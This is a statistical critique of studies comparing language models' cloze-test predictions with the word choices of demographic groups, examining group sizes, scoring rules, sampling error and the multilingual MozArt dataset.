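Given any two groups, two models match the same one better roughly 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "systematically disfavor" about young non-white men. It fairly describes the average over 17 models but is a poor guide to how any single model orders the groups.

Zhang and colleagues report an average correlation between rankings of 0.34 within model families and 0.32 between them. This small difference gives little support to their observation that models of the same family usually have more similar rankings. GPT-2 large has a correlation of only 0.1 with each of the other three GPT-2 models, although all four have the same design. If the rankings mainly reflected what a model had learned from its training text, one would expect models this similar to agree more.

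Zhang and colleagues do not report how the whole sample's most common word for each sentence would score against each group's list if it were scored as a model's answer. This baseline would make the rankings easier to interpret. Some groups would presumably match it better than others, and a model that had learned only these words would have the same group gap. Only the difference between that gap and a tested model's gap would point to a sociolect in the model itself.

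### Where the paper, the norms and the press release disagree

The number of participants differs between the two articles. Peelle and colleagues began with 309 people, excluded six whose native language was not English, and reported on the remaining 303, including 163 women and 136 men. Zhang and colleagues report 307, including 165 women and 138 men. The two extra women and two extra men account for the whole difference, so Zhang and colleagues most likely included four of the six excluded people. Four people could matter a great deal in a group of three, though they would matter little in a group of 51.

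The list of models in the paper's methods section has 18 entries, but one of the BERT models appears twice, so the true number is 17, as in the results. The list includes the cased version of DistilBERT, but the results give the uncased one.

In its release, the University of Copenhagen states the finding more strongly than the paper does, saying that young non-white men get "significantly worse" predictions than their white counterparts in as many as a tenth of cases. This figure seems to come from the 10-point gap of the small ELECTRA generator, the most extreme of the 17 models. The paper contains no test of statistical significance for the gaps. Søgaard also says in the release that larger models seem to have more bias, but according to the abstract of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, larger models reduce some of the gaps, except in the BERT family.

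The release also attributes people's choice of words partly to where in a country they come from, but the study examined age, gender, ethnicity and education, not geography. The release's example is "I closed the door to my ____", which some people might complete with "holiday home" and others with "dorm room" or "garage". Only "garage" could have counted in the study, because the other two answers have more than one word.

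In *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, Chang and Bergen shorten the result further, saying that the models performed best for young white men and worst for young non-white men. This summary leaves out education and the older white speakers whom the models also matched poorly. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that the models match white people better at every age.

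## Whether small groups and scoring rules could produce the English gaps

Groups in the English study range from 2 to 51 members, and P@1 compares each model with a list of words pooled from a group's members. Differences in group size can therefore produce gaps even between people who choose words in exactly the same way. The calculations below use the published figures to estimate how large such gaps could be. They are not in the paper by Zhang and colleagues, and they rest on simplifying assumptions, most of which could be replaced with exact figures from the raw data that Peelle and colleagues put online.

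### Few people behind the extremes

The two groups of young non-white men together have between 5 and 21 members. Zhang and colleagues list the less educated group among their four outliers. The four groups furthest from the average have 2, 3, 4 and 9 members, so the less educated group probably has no more than nine.

Testing more sentences does not make up for having few people in a group. With 3,085 sentences, researchers can measure quite precisely how often a model matches the words of nine young non-white men, but they cannot tell whether nine others would have answered similarly.

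The annotators' agreement with the majority gives a rough idea of this uncertainty. Within the 16 groups, individual scores have a pooled standard deviation of about 7.4 points. If a group's members are a random sample of the population they stand for, the 95 percent margin of error for the average of n people is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × 7.4 / √n

This gives 6.5 points for 5 people and 3.2 points for 21. The models' median group gap of 5.7 points is on a different scale, but it is small enough that a few unusual people could noticeably affect it.

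One such person probably accounts for the lowest group average in the study, 58.1 percent, which comes from a group of three. The highest score in the group is 69.3 percent and the lowest is 37.0, so the remaining score must be about 68.0, which also fits the published standard deviation. Two of the three therefore agreed with the majority more often than the average white annotator, who scored 66.4. Without the person who scored 37.0, the group would be about level with the highest white group. That score could come from someone with an unusual vocabulary, a careless worker or a non-native speaker. Peelle and colleagues excluded non-native speakers, but Zhang and colleagues seem to have kept them.

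Many of the other extreme scores seem to come from people who answered very few sentences. There were 62 lists, 61 with 50 sentences and one with 35, and participants completed anywhere from one to all of them. The lowest scores in four of the groups are 34.3, 37.1, 45.7 and 51.4 percent, which correspond to 12, 13, 16 and 18 matches out of 35. The highest score in five groups is 80.0 percent, or 40 out of 50. A score from 50 sentences has a standard error of almost 7 points, yet it counts as much in the group average as a score from 3,000 sentences.

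The group with the highest agreement, 75.4 percent, has two people, one with 80.0 percent and the other with 70.8. If the first person completed only one list of 50 sentences, a single different answer from them would have moved the group's average by one percentage point.

### Larger groups have longer lists

If a group's list holds every word its members gave, a larger group has a longer list, and a model's first word is more likely to be on it. Suppose each person gives a certain word with probability p, independently of the others. Each answer then misses the word with probability 1 − p, and the probability that it appears at least once among m answers is:

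P(word on the list) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

If each person has a probability p = 0.25 of answering with a particular word, the chance that at least one person does is 0.44 with two answers and 0.94 with ten. A model that answers with that word scores more than twice as high on average against the larger group, even though people in both groups are equally likely to use it.

Only about 35 percent of the people Peelle and colleagues recruited answered any given sentence. At that rate, a group of 51 would give about 18 answers per sentence, and a group of 3 about one.

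The sentence about the man who hated bees shows how much this could matter. In *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024) gave it to several models, and RoBERTa base ranked "swarm" first while GPT-2 ranked "bee" first. The table shows how often each word would be on a group's full list if every group had the same preferences.

| Group members | Answers per sentence | "hive" (p = 0.43) | "swarm" (p = 0.19) | "bee" (p = 0.09) |
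|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1 | 43% | 19% | 9% |
| 11 | about 4 | 89% | 57% | 31% |
| 20 | about 7 | 98% | 77% | 48% |
| 51 | about 18 | almost 100% | 98% | 82% |

GPT-2's answer would match the group of 51 about nine times as often as the group of 3. The eight non-white groups have at most 11 members each and the eight white groups have at least 19, so using full lists would favor every white group over every non-white group.

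Zhang and colleagues define the list as the r most frequent completions in a group but give no value for r, so they may not have used full lists. A limit on length would reduce the advantage of large groups without removing it. With a limit of five words, for example, a large group's list would lose its rarer words, but a group that gave only one answer would still have a one-word list.

Setting r to 1 would give every group a list of the same length, but the favorite word would still be less reliable in a small group, and four people who gave four different words would have no favorite. The published scores cannot have come from one-word lists, because MRR would then be at least as high as P@1, and it is lower for all 17 models.

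Results from another model also suggest that the lists had several words. Jacobs and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, which is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, ranked people's most common answer first in 28 percent of the sentences. The smallest GPT-2 had an average P@1 of 39.9 percent in the English study. The two models learned from different text, but a list of several words would easily account for the 12-point difference.

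The published gaps are nevertheless much smaller than full lists would produce. In the table above, the smallest and largest groups differ by over 50 points for every word, while the models' gaps range from 3.6 to 10.0 points. Some of the scores for small groups also look too high. RoBERTa large scores at least 58.4 percent for every group, but when only one member of a group has answered a sentence, the model has to give that person's word. In 60 percent of the sentences, no more than half of the annotators gave the most common completion, so even a model that always gave it would match a single annotator no more than half the time on those sentences.

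There are at least two possible explanations. The smallest groups may include people who completed nearly all the lists. Alternatively, Zhang and colleagues may have calculated the scores differently from their definition, for example by comparing the model with one list from all annotators and using only the sentences that a group's members had answered. The gaps would then reflect which sentences people completed rather than which words they chose. The paper's definition does not support this second explanation, and only the code could show how the scores were calculated.

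A scoring rule can produce group differences in other fields too. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes a statistical toolbox for comparing a medical model's performance across patient groups. When Sutariya and Petersen applied it to a skin lesion classifier, accuracy differed significantly between groups, but there was no significant difference on a measure that does not depend on how common malignant lesions are in each group. For cloze data, the equivalent would be a score that does not depend on how many people answered.

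### A predictor that knows only the majority

A program that always gave the majority completion would have no sociolect of its own, but it would match some groups better than others. The makeup of the sample would partly determine which groups it matched better.

White annotators have the most influence on which completion is in the majority because they make up 84 percent of those who stated their ethnicity. Suppose 60 percent of white annotators finish a sentence with "cup" and 40 percent with "mug", while the shares are reversed among non-white annotators. "Cup" then gets about 57 percent of all answers, so the program matches 60 percent of white annotators and 40 percent of the others. If 84 percent of the sample were non-white instead, "mug" would win and the gap would be reversed.

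The makeup of the sample affects how far each group appears to be from the majority, but not a language model's predictions, which are made without access to these answers. Each person's own answers also count toward the majority, which makes the comparison partly circular. The largest group supplies about 18 of the 104 answers to an average sentence, compared with one from the group of three.

The models' largest gap, 10 points, is not on the same scale as the 17-point gap in people's own agreement with the majority, so the smaller figure doesn't show that models treat groups more equally than the majority program would. Zhang and colleagues averaged individual scores for people, giving each person equal weight. They define a model's score by the group's pooled list, to which a person who completed 62 lists contributes far more than one who completed a single list.

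The "hive" column in the table above shows the difference. The majority program would always answer "hive". With full lists, this would match the group of 3 in 43 percent of cases and the group of 51 almost always, even though 43 percent of the people in both groups gave that word. The program's gap is therefore comparable to the models' gaps only if it is calculated with the same lists and rules.

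### The range of 16 noisy scores

The group gap is the range of the groups' scores, so it tends to grow with the number of groups even if they do not really differ. Minitab's table *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* gives the expected range of 16 independent observations from a normal distribution as 3.532 standard deviations. Random errors with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points in each group's score would therefore be enough to produce the models' median gap of 5.7 points.

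This is a plausible error for a very small group. A score near 50 percent has a standard error of 1.6 points if it comes from 1,000 sentences, about as many as the average annotator answered. The error is less plausible for large groups, whose members together answered nearly every sentence.

The range also varies by chance. According to Minitab, the standard deviation of the range for 16 observations is 0.75 times that of the individual scores, or 1.2 points here. With errors of 1.6 points, any gap between about 3 and 8 points would be unsurprising. All the models except the two ELECTRA generators have gaps of this size, so the order of the other 15 from most to least fair may mean little. The ELECTRA gaps of 9.0 and 10.0 points would need another explanation, such as larger errors or a real difference.

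The assumption of equal errors does not hold, because averages from small groups vary more. A calculation can allow for this in the human scores. Suppose everyone belongs to a single population with an average agreement of 66 percent and a standard deviation of 7.4 points, and people fall at random into groups of the actual sizes. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and lowest group averages is about 10 points. Chance could therefore account for more than half of the 17-point human gap, but it would not usually produce a gap that large.

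Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the range and several similar measures overstate the true differences between groups, particularly when some groups are small. The variance has the advantage that its expected error is known:

expected variance of observed scores = true variance + average squared standard error

Subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the human averages gives an estimate of the true variance between groups. The 16 human averages have a variance of 16.0, or a standard deviation of 4.0 points. If people vary equally within every group, the average squared standard error is 7.3, which leaves a true standard deviation of 2.9 points. Using each group's own variation instead gives 15.3 and leaves only about 0.9 points. The results differ so much because two, three or four people are too few to estimate a group's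 variation well. By these estimates, sampling error accounts for between about half and nearly all of the variance among the human averages.

An analysis of variance gives a similar result. Membership in one of the 16 groups accounts for about 8 percent of the variance in individuals' agreement with the majority, and random groups of the same sizes would account for 5 percent on average. The result is borderline, since a share at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 20. Zhang and colleagues do not publish the figures needed to repeat the calculation for the models.

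Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared how often it correctly identified high earners in different groups. With the usual method, the rates appeared to differ clearly by race and by age. After the correction, they could no longer rule out equal rates across races or across age groups.

### Seventeen models but one sample

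The 17 models show a similar pattern, but they were all compared with the same set of human answers, so they do not replicate one another as 17 studies with new participants would.

The models also agree only weakly about which groups they match best. Of the 136 pairs of models, 128 have a Kendall's tau between 0.1 and 0.5. When two rankings of n items without ties are unrelated, tau has an average of zero and a standard deviation of:

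SD(τ) = √[2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))]

For 16 groups, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so a single pair of models would need a correlation of about 0.36 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Only 59 pairs have a published value of 0.4 or more, but that is still far more than unrelated rankings would produce, so the models' rankings have something in common. This could come from a shared preference for certain groups' words or from the human lists, which are the same for every model.

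Testing new participants could separate these explanations. Another option is to randomly split each large group in half, then rank the groups for one model using the first halves and for another model using the second. If the rankings still agreed, the quirks of individual people could not explain the agreement. This would not work for the smallest groups, because a half might be only one person.

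### The effect of dividing people in two

The older half of the participants covers 35 years, from age 38 through 72, and the younger half covers only 17. This split groups a 38-year-old with 72-year-olds rather than with 37-year-olds.

A division like this can hide a real effect. If models matched people around 38 best and both younger and older people less well, the two halves could have the same average. Merging all non-white annotators can hide differences in the same way.

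Small groups can also obscure the cause of a difference. Suppose most of the young non-white men were Asian American and most of the older ones were Black. A difference between these two ethnic groups would then look like an effect of age. Larger groups may be more balanced, but a group of four can easily have an unusual mix. And if one of three members is 37, moving the age boundary by one year can remove a third of the group.

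*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that selection bias can invalidate comparisons between groups unless researchers state their assumptions about how the selection happened. Here, participants chose to work on Mechanical Turk and decided how many lists to complete. If young and old workers, or white and non-white workers, had different reasons for these choices, a comparison of the groups would partly reflect those reasons.

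### The best case for the original reading

Group size alone cannot explain the whole pattern, because it would give all eight white groups better matches than the eight non-white groups. Zhang and colleagues also found a poor match for older white speakers, whose groups all have at least 19 members. The study had slightly more annotators aged 38 and over than under 38, so there is no obvious reason for older white people to have had much shorter lists.

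The worst-matched group's rank is also unusually consistent. It averages 13.8 out of 16 across the 17 models, even though they differ in design, size and training text. This could result from a quirk in the human answers or from a real difference in vocabulary that none of the models has learned.

The human scores also offer some support. Non-white annotators agreed with the majority 2.9 points less often than white annotators, with a margin of error of about 2.8 points. This comparison uses all 47 non-white annotators, so it depends much less on individual people than a comparison of the 16 groups does. If models mostly learn common usage, they should match the non-white annotators somewhat less often. However, this argument applies to non-white people in general, not to young men in particular.

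Finally, the errors could have hidden real gaps for some groups or made them look smaller than they are. Differences between people in a small group may have cancelled out, and a list of the ten most likely vocabulary items misses many answers that a model splits into pieces.

### A reanalysis that could decide

A new analysis of the public data would ideally score each person separately, so that a group's size no longer affected its score. It could measure the probability that a model assigns to the word each person wrote. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* applies a version of this method to the same sentences, using the probability of the first piece of each answer. This includes answers that the model's vocabulary splits into several pieces, but different words that begin with the same piece receive the same probability.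 The models tested there have up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the analysis would need only modest computing power.

Those models greatly underestimate how often people give common answers. On average, they assigned a probability of around 25 percent to words that 75 percent of people gave. The scores would therefore be useful for comparing people, but not for estimating how many people choose a word.

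For each answer, the researchers could also calculate the share of other people who gave the same word and use it as the majority baseline. They could weight the answers so that white and non-white annotators had equal influence. A statistical model could then estimate the effects of age and education (both in years), gender and ethnicity, while allowing for differences between individuals and between sentences. If the group differences disappeared after adjusting for the baseline, the gaps would reflect language models matching people who give common answers better. If the differences remained, that would be much better evidence that the language models had learned one group's vocabulary in particular.

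The researchers could test the original group gap by shuffling the demographic profiles among the 299 people while keeping each person's answers together. They would do this thousands of times, recalculating the gap with the original scoring rule after each shuffle. Group sizes, list lengths and the number of sentences each person answered would stay realistic. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled gaps were at least as large as the actual one, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

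Sutariya and Petersen use a similar test and recommend choosing the comparisons before looking at the results, because sixteen groups form 120 pairs and the most extreme pair will nearly always look impressive. They suggest comparing each group only with the group that differs from it on every attribute. For example, young non-white men with less education would be compared with older white women with more education. This leaves eight comparisons, but it cannot show which attribute is responsible for a difference.

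Their toolbox can also exclude groups below a minimum size. In the English data, a minimum of 12 would remove every non-white group. Lum and colleagues warn that such exclusions may further marginalize already marginalized people, and their correction keeps small groups in the analysis. Combining the 47 non-white annotators is another option, but it would hide any differences among them.

Even a careful reanalysis might not settle the question about young non-white men, because it could find no significant difference even if the true gap were several points. The *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database* includes individual answers from up to 232 people and could provide a second test of some demographic differences, but it is in German and has only 619 sentences. A new English sample would need roughly 850 people, about 53 in each of the 16 groups, to estimate every group's average agreement with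 the majority to within 2 points. That is nearly three times as many people as Peelle and colleagues recruited.

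## The four-language study of gender and native language

For a study published in October 2022, Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard recruited their own participants instead of reusing older norms. They asked whether a multilingual model that matches different groups about equally well in one language also does so in others. Their dataset, MozArt, has answers from 240 people, 60 each for English, Spanish, German and French. Within each language, they aimed for equal numbers of native men, native women, non-native men and non-native women. The groups are much more even in size than those in the English study, but each has only about 15 people.

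### The same hundred sentences in four languages

The 100 sentences come from the proceedings of the European Parliament, which exist in all four languages. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard took them from a collection built for a 2006 machine translation contest. The collection links each word to its translation, so they could remove the same word from every version of a sentence.

The researchers removed one noun, verb, adjective or adverb per sentence, and only if it corresponded to exactly one word in each of the other languages. They avoided words that were too easy to guess, such as auxiliary verbs and parts of fixed expressions, and words that hardly anyone could guess, such as proper names and technical terms. They checked by hand that the sentences made sense out of context.

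If each language had its own sentences, a larger gap between groups in German than in English might only mean that the German sentences were harder or covered subjects some groups knew better. Translation keeps the subject the same, but not necessarily the difficulty. For example, the English item "We want to ___ innovation" becomes "Wir wollen zur Innovation ___" in German, with the blank at the end and a preposition that limits which verbs fit.

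The variety of answers also differed by language, with the 600 or so answers in each containing 374 different words in English, 427 in Spanish, 442 in French and 443 in German. The sentences were so open that even in English, the six or so people who completed each one gave at least 3.7 different words on average, and no single guess could match most people.

In a larger study, *Not that cloze*, Bautista and Martin (2026) asked 60 French speakers and 60 Spanish speakers to complete the same 330 sentences, translated into their own languages. The average entropy was similar, at 1.05 bits in French and 0.93 in Spanish. But the entropies of individual sentences correlated at only 0.55 between the two languages, compared with 0.67 between two halves of either group. For a sentence about an elderly woman who bought potatoes and eggs because she wanted to prepare something, 90 percent of the Spanish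 speakers wrote "tortilla", while only 40 percent of the French speakers wrote the equivalent, "omelette".

### Participants and scores

The participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and each completed ten sentences. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard counted people as native speakers if their first language was the language of the sentences. The others had said they were fluent in it. All instructions were in the same language, which should have kept out people who could barely read it, but the researchers report no proficiency test.

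They compared the answers with predictions from three multilingual base models: mBERT, a version of BERT; XLM-R, a relative of RoBERTa; and mT5, from Google. The table gives P@1 in percent.

| Model | Group | English | Spanish | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | Native men | 13.3 | 12.7 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| mBERT | Native women | 13.3 | 12.0 | 15.3 | 8.0 |
| mBERT | Non-native men | 12.7 | 12.4 | 11.4 | 3.6 |
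| mBERT | Non-native women | 13.3 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| XLM-R | Native men | 16.7 | 13.3 | 20.7 | 16.7 |
| XLM-R | Native women | 16.0 | 15.3 | 24.0 | 17.3 |
| XLM-R | Non-native men | 15.3 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 11.4 |
| XLM-R | Non-native women | 20.0 | 14.7 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| mT5 | Native men | 2.0 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| mT5 | Native women | 4.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| mT5 | Non-native men | 2.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
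| mT5 | Non-native women | 3.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 6.2 |

The paper defines P@1 much as Zhang and colleagues did, but its published scores appear to come from a simpler calculation. Every score for a native group is a multiple of 1/150, which fits the 150 answers that 15 people would give to ten sentences each. The non-native groups' scores mostly fit totals of between 140 and 170 answers. So the researchers probably scored each answer separately and reported the share that were identical to the model's top-ranked word. This would improve on the English study, because a larger group would gain no advantage from having a longer list of answers.

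mT5 was trained to restore stretches of text that could be several tokens long, so it tends to fill a gap with more than one token. It scored low because Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard restricted it to single words. They suggest that further training on cloze tests would improve the match. In English, mT5's first word matched 3 answers from native men, 6 from native women, 3 from non-native men and 5 from non-native women, which leaves little to compare between the groups.

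### German and English

XLM-R has the widest gap of any model and language, 10.9 points in German between native and non-native women. Its first choice matched 36 of the 150 answers from native women (24.0 percent) and 31 of the 150 from native men (20.7 percent). Among non-native speakers, it matched 21 answers from women (13.1 percent) and 21 from men (15.0 percent). Those percentages differ only because the women seem to have given about 160 answers and the men about 140.

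In English, XLM-R matched the most answers from non-native women (30), followed by native men (25), native women (24) and non-native men (23). Non-native women lose their lead on P@5, where they score 36.7 percent and native men score 39.3 percent. With mBERT, the four English groups differ by at most one match (20, 20, 19 and 20).

Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard also use "disparity" to mean how much one group's score varies between languages, which is easy to misread. In XLM-R, native women have the highest disparity by this measure. They are also the group the model matches best, averaging 18.2 percent, and their scores vary mainly because their German score is so high.

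### The precision of 150 answers

When a group gives 150 answers, one answer changes its score by about 0.7 points. If the answers are independent and the true rate of matches is p, the standard error of a score from n answers is:

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

For a score of 15 percent, the standard error is 2.9 points. The standard error of the difference between two such groups is √2 times as large, or 4.1 points, so a difference would have to be about 8 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. Of XLM-R's 24 pairs of groups within the same language, only two differ by that much. Both are in German, where native women score well above non-native men and non-native women.

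Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard summarize each language by the standard deviation of its four group scores. For XLM-R, this is 1.8 points in English, 0.8 in Spanish, 4.4 in German and 2.6 in French. If the groups did not really differ, the typical value for scores near 15 percent would be 2.9 × √(3/4), or about 2.5 points. The French figure is about what chance would produce, and the English and Spanish figures are lower. Their conclusion that the models are not equally fair across languages therefore depends largely on the German result. The near tie in mBERT's English scores is also weak evidence of its fairness, since chance alone would normally produce larger gaps between the groups.

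The standard error also depends on the score. At mT5's score of 5 percent, it is only 1.8 points. A model that matches more answers will show larger chance differences between groups, which may partly explain why XLM-R, the most accurate of the three, also has larger differences in P@1.

Combining men and women doubles the number of answers and gives a better test for differences by native language. The XLM-R figures below are calculated from the published percentages and do not appear in the paper.

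| Language | Measure | Native | Non-native | Difference in points | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | P@1 | 16.3% | 17.7% | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | P@1 | 14.3% | 14.1% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| German | P@1 | 22.3% | 14.0% | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| French | P@1 | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| English | P@5 | 35.0% | 33.7% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Spanish | P@5 | 28.0% | 31.6% | −3.6 | −1.0 |
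| German | P@5 | 36.3% | 20.7% | 15.7 | 4.3 |
| French | P@5 | 34.0% | 26.2% | 7.8 | 2.1 |

A difference of 2.7 standard errors would occur by chance less than once in 100 tests. But with three models and four languages there are 12 tests, and the probability of at least one such difference by chance is closer to one in ten. The German P@1 result is therefore suggestive at best. The P@5 result is much stronger and would remain significant after any reasonable correction for multiple tests.

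The formula treats all answers as independent, but each person gave ten, so a few non-native participants with weak German could lower their group's score a lot. If two answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the standard errors would be about a fifth larger, and the German differences would shrink to 2.2 and 3.6 standard errors. The groups also can't have answered exactly the same mix of sentences, because 150 answers don't divide evenly among 100 sentences. The German difference on P@5 is still probably more than noise. The other two models show German differences in the same direction, but they were compared with the same 60 people, so they add little independent evidence.

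The p-values in the paper test whether each group's rank correlation between people's answers and a model's predictions differs from zero, not whether two groups' correlations differ from each other. For mBERT in Spanish, the correlation is 0.23 for native men (p = 0.01) and 0.07 for native women (p = 0.42). With about 150 answers per group, these correlations are only about 1.4 standard errors apart, too small a gap to conclude that mBERT matches the men better. The same rough calculation for XLM-R in German, where native women have a correlation of 0.45 and non-native women 0.11, gives a difference of about three standard errors, in line with the other German results.

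### Native language as a group attribute

Even if a model really does match native and non-native speakers at different rates, the model may not be the cause. People completing sentences in a second language give more varied answers, so any single guess will tend to match fewer of their answers.

In Bautista and Martin's test of French sentences written to have predictable endings, the average entropy was 1.05 bits for French speakers, 1.50 for Spanish speakers fluent in French and 1.47 for English speakers fluent in French. *Reduced false memory effects for predictable words in L2 speakers of German* (Haeuser and Grüter, 2025) reports a smaller pretest of German sentences, in which 94 percent of answers from 33 native speakers were the expected noun, compared with 85 percent from 17 learners. A program that always gave the expected noun would therefore have a nine-point gap in German, close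 to XLM-R's 8.3 points, without having learned anything about either group. MozArt's sentences are much less predictable, so the two gaps are similar in size partly by coincidence, but one would expect them to be in the same direction.

It is harder to explain why XLM-R has a gap in German but not in English or Spanish. Proficiency is one possible explanation. Wang, Sendek and Swaab (2026), in *Do Monolingual Norms Reflect Bilingual Expectations?*, collected English completions from 37 monolinguals, 170 Spanish–English bilinguals and 135 Mandarin–English bilinguals. The monolinguals gave the most consistent completions. Among the Mandarin–English bilinguals, people with better English gave more consistent completions. The Spanish–English bilinguals showed a weaker, statistically uncertain trend in the same direction.

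If the non-native English speakers in MozArt knew English better than the non-native German speakers knew German, that difference alone could produce a gap in one language and not the other. The parallel design cannot rule this out, because it holds the sentences constant across languages but uses different people, who presumably also differ in their first languages and in how well they know the language of the test.

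"Non-native" is also a broad category, and it is not clear whether a person's particular first language matters beyond how well they know the second. Bautista and Martin found that French sentences that were open for the Spanish speakers were usually open for the English speakers too. The correlation between the two groups was 0.70, about as high as between two halves of the same group. This suggests that not being dominant in French mattered more than which language people spoke best. However, both groups came from Western Europe, and the comparison covers how varied the answers were, not which words people chose.

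Reading times suggest a more specific effect of first language. Issam, Winther and Frank (2026), in *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading*, trained small GPT-2 models on English and one of 11 other languages, then used them to predict how long people with various first languages looked at each word of an English text. A model trained on the reader's own first language generally did better than one trained on another. For the total time spent on a word, the matching model added significant information in 77 percent of comparisons and the other model in 64 percent. The matching model had no such advantage for the first glance at a word. A reader's first language seems to affect behavior in a way that a model can capture, at least in reading, but nobody has yet shown the same for completions.

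### Comparison with the English study and later research

Gender is the only attribute that both studies analyzed. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard recorded age but did not analyze it, and MozArt has no information on education or ethnicity. The English norms were meant to include only native speakers.

The two studies show no consistent gender pattern. Zhang and colleagues found the best match for a group of white men and the worst for young non-white men. In MozArt, XLM-R's average P@1 over the four languages is 1.3 points higher for women than for men, while mBERT's is 0.4 points higher for men. Both differences are within the noise. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard report that non-native men often have the lowest MRR, except in Spanish. Together, the studies don't establish that models match minority men worst, because one minority is non-white and the other is non-native, and mBERT's lowest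 average P@1 is for non-native women.

By December 2026, no later study appears to have used MozArt, and none appears to have compared newer models with people's completions by demographic group. Among the closest studies, *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* pools all participants' answers, and *Clozing the Gap* (2026), which compares how well models' predictions and cloze data predict reading times, covers only native speakers of English. *Native Design Bias* (2024) tests how accurately models respond to prompts written by native and non-native speakers, not whether the models would choose the same words as either group. In October 2026, Bautista and Martin were still calling for more systematic comparisons of models and completions across groups.

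Some of this work would need no new participants. MozArt is public, and its records include each person's age, nationality, country of residence, other fluent languages and completion time. Researchers could run a current model on the 100 sentences and check, for example, whether it matches non-native speakers of German better if they live in a German-speaking country. The dataset has about 30 non-native speakers of German, so only a very large difference would be detectable.

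## Model size, training text and other possible causes

None of the cloze studies that compared demographic groups altered the models they tested. Zhang and colleagues used existing models, so their results can show that wider gaps are correlated with a certain model size or kind of training text, but not that either one causes them. Other researchers have run experiments on parts of the causal question, mostly without comparing demographic groups.

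### How the gap changes with size

Zhang and colleagues give three accounts of how size affects fairness. In the abstract, they say that size helps all but BERT models. In the introduction, they say that bigger models are fairer for ELECTRA and GPT-2 but less fair for BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT. In the conclusion, they replace DistilBERT with RoBERTa in the second group. The conclusion must be correct, because they tested only one size of DistilBERT. The abstract agrees with it if "BERT models" includes ALBERT and RoBERTa, which are variants of BERT.

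In the University of Copenhagen press release, Søgaard's remark about larger models applies only to the most common type at the time, by which he probably also means BERT and related models.

The table compares the smallest and largest versions in each family. The first two columns are in percentage points, and the last is calculated from the published figures.

| Models | P@1 gap | MRR gap | P@1 gap divided by average P@1 |
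|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 4.9 → 5.7 | 4.9 → 4.2 | 10.3% → 10.5% |
| BERT, uncased | 4.9 → 6.1 | 6.3 → 6.0 | 9.9% → 11.2% |
| ALBERT | 4.6 → 6.5 | 3.2 → 3.7 | 13.7% → 12.3% |
| RoBERTa | 4.9 → 6.7 | 3.5 → 7.0 | 8.6% → 10.8% |
| ELECTRA | 10.0 → 9.0 | 7.5 → 6.6 | 29.5% → 19.0% |
| GPT-2 | 4.9 → 3.6 | 3.7 → 3.2 | 12.3% → 6.8% |

As BERT models get larger, their gap grows on P@1 but shrinks on MRR, so whether larger BERT models are less fair depends on the measure. RoBERTa is the only family whose gap grows with size in all three columns. Gaps also don't always change steadily with size within a family. The three smaller GPT-2 models have almost the same P@1 gap, and only the largest has a smaller one.

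These changes are also small compared with the likely error. The earlier estimate was that random errors produce gaps with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the difference between two independent gaps would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The six changes in P@1 range from 0.8 to 1.9 points. The 1.7 figure may be too high, because every model was compared with the same human answers and the errors are therefore not fully independent. But across all 17 models, the correlation between average P@1 and the P@1 gap is only −0.20, which is too weak to distinguish from zero.

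Size has a much clearer effect on the scores themselves. In every family, the largest model's lowest group P@1 is higher than the smallest model's. In four of the six comparisons, it is also higher than the smallest model's highest group P@1. RoBERTa's gap grew by 1.8 points, but its lowest group score rose from 54.3 to 58.4 percent.

### Why a better average fit need not narrow the gap

The Pythia models allow a cleaner test of size because they share a design and were trained on the same text collection, the Pile. Jacobs and colleagues compared them with people on the 3,085 sentences that Zhang and colleagues used. For each sentence, they ranked the human answers twice, by how many people gave each answer and by the probability the model assigned to it, then correlated the two rankings.

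Larger models agreed better with people, but the correlation stayed below 0.5 and improved little beyond 410 million parameters. Longer training also helped, but for the 160-million-parameter model, the correlation leveled off after about 50,000 of 143,000 training steps.

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* confirms the pattern with models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The best model reached a rank correlation of about 0.48 but still greatly underestimated common answers. The paper also compares the models with a simple program that counts how often a word follows the preceding four words on Wikipedia. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model correlated more strongly with this program (0.57) than the 2.8-billion-parameter one did (0.44), so larger models apparently rely less on stock phrases.

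This is good experimental evidence that size improves the average match, at least for one design and one body of text. But both papers pool all the participants, so neither can show how size affects the gaps between groups.

A better average can even widen the gap. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another write "cup", as in the earlier example, a poor model that answers "dog" has no gap, while a better one that answers "cup" has a gap of 20 points. More generally, suppose a model gives the most common completion in a share q of sentences and a useless word in the rest. If M is the share of a group's answers that match the most common completion, the gap in individual agreement is:

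gap = q × (M for the best-matched group − M for the worst-matched group)

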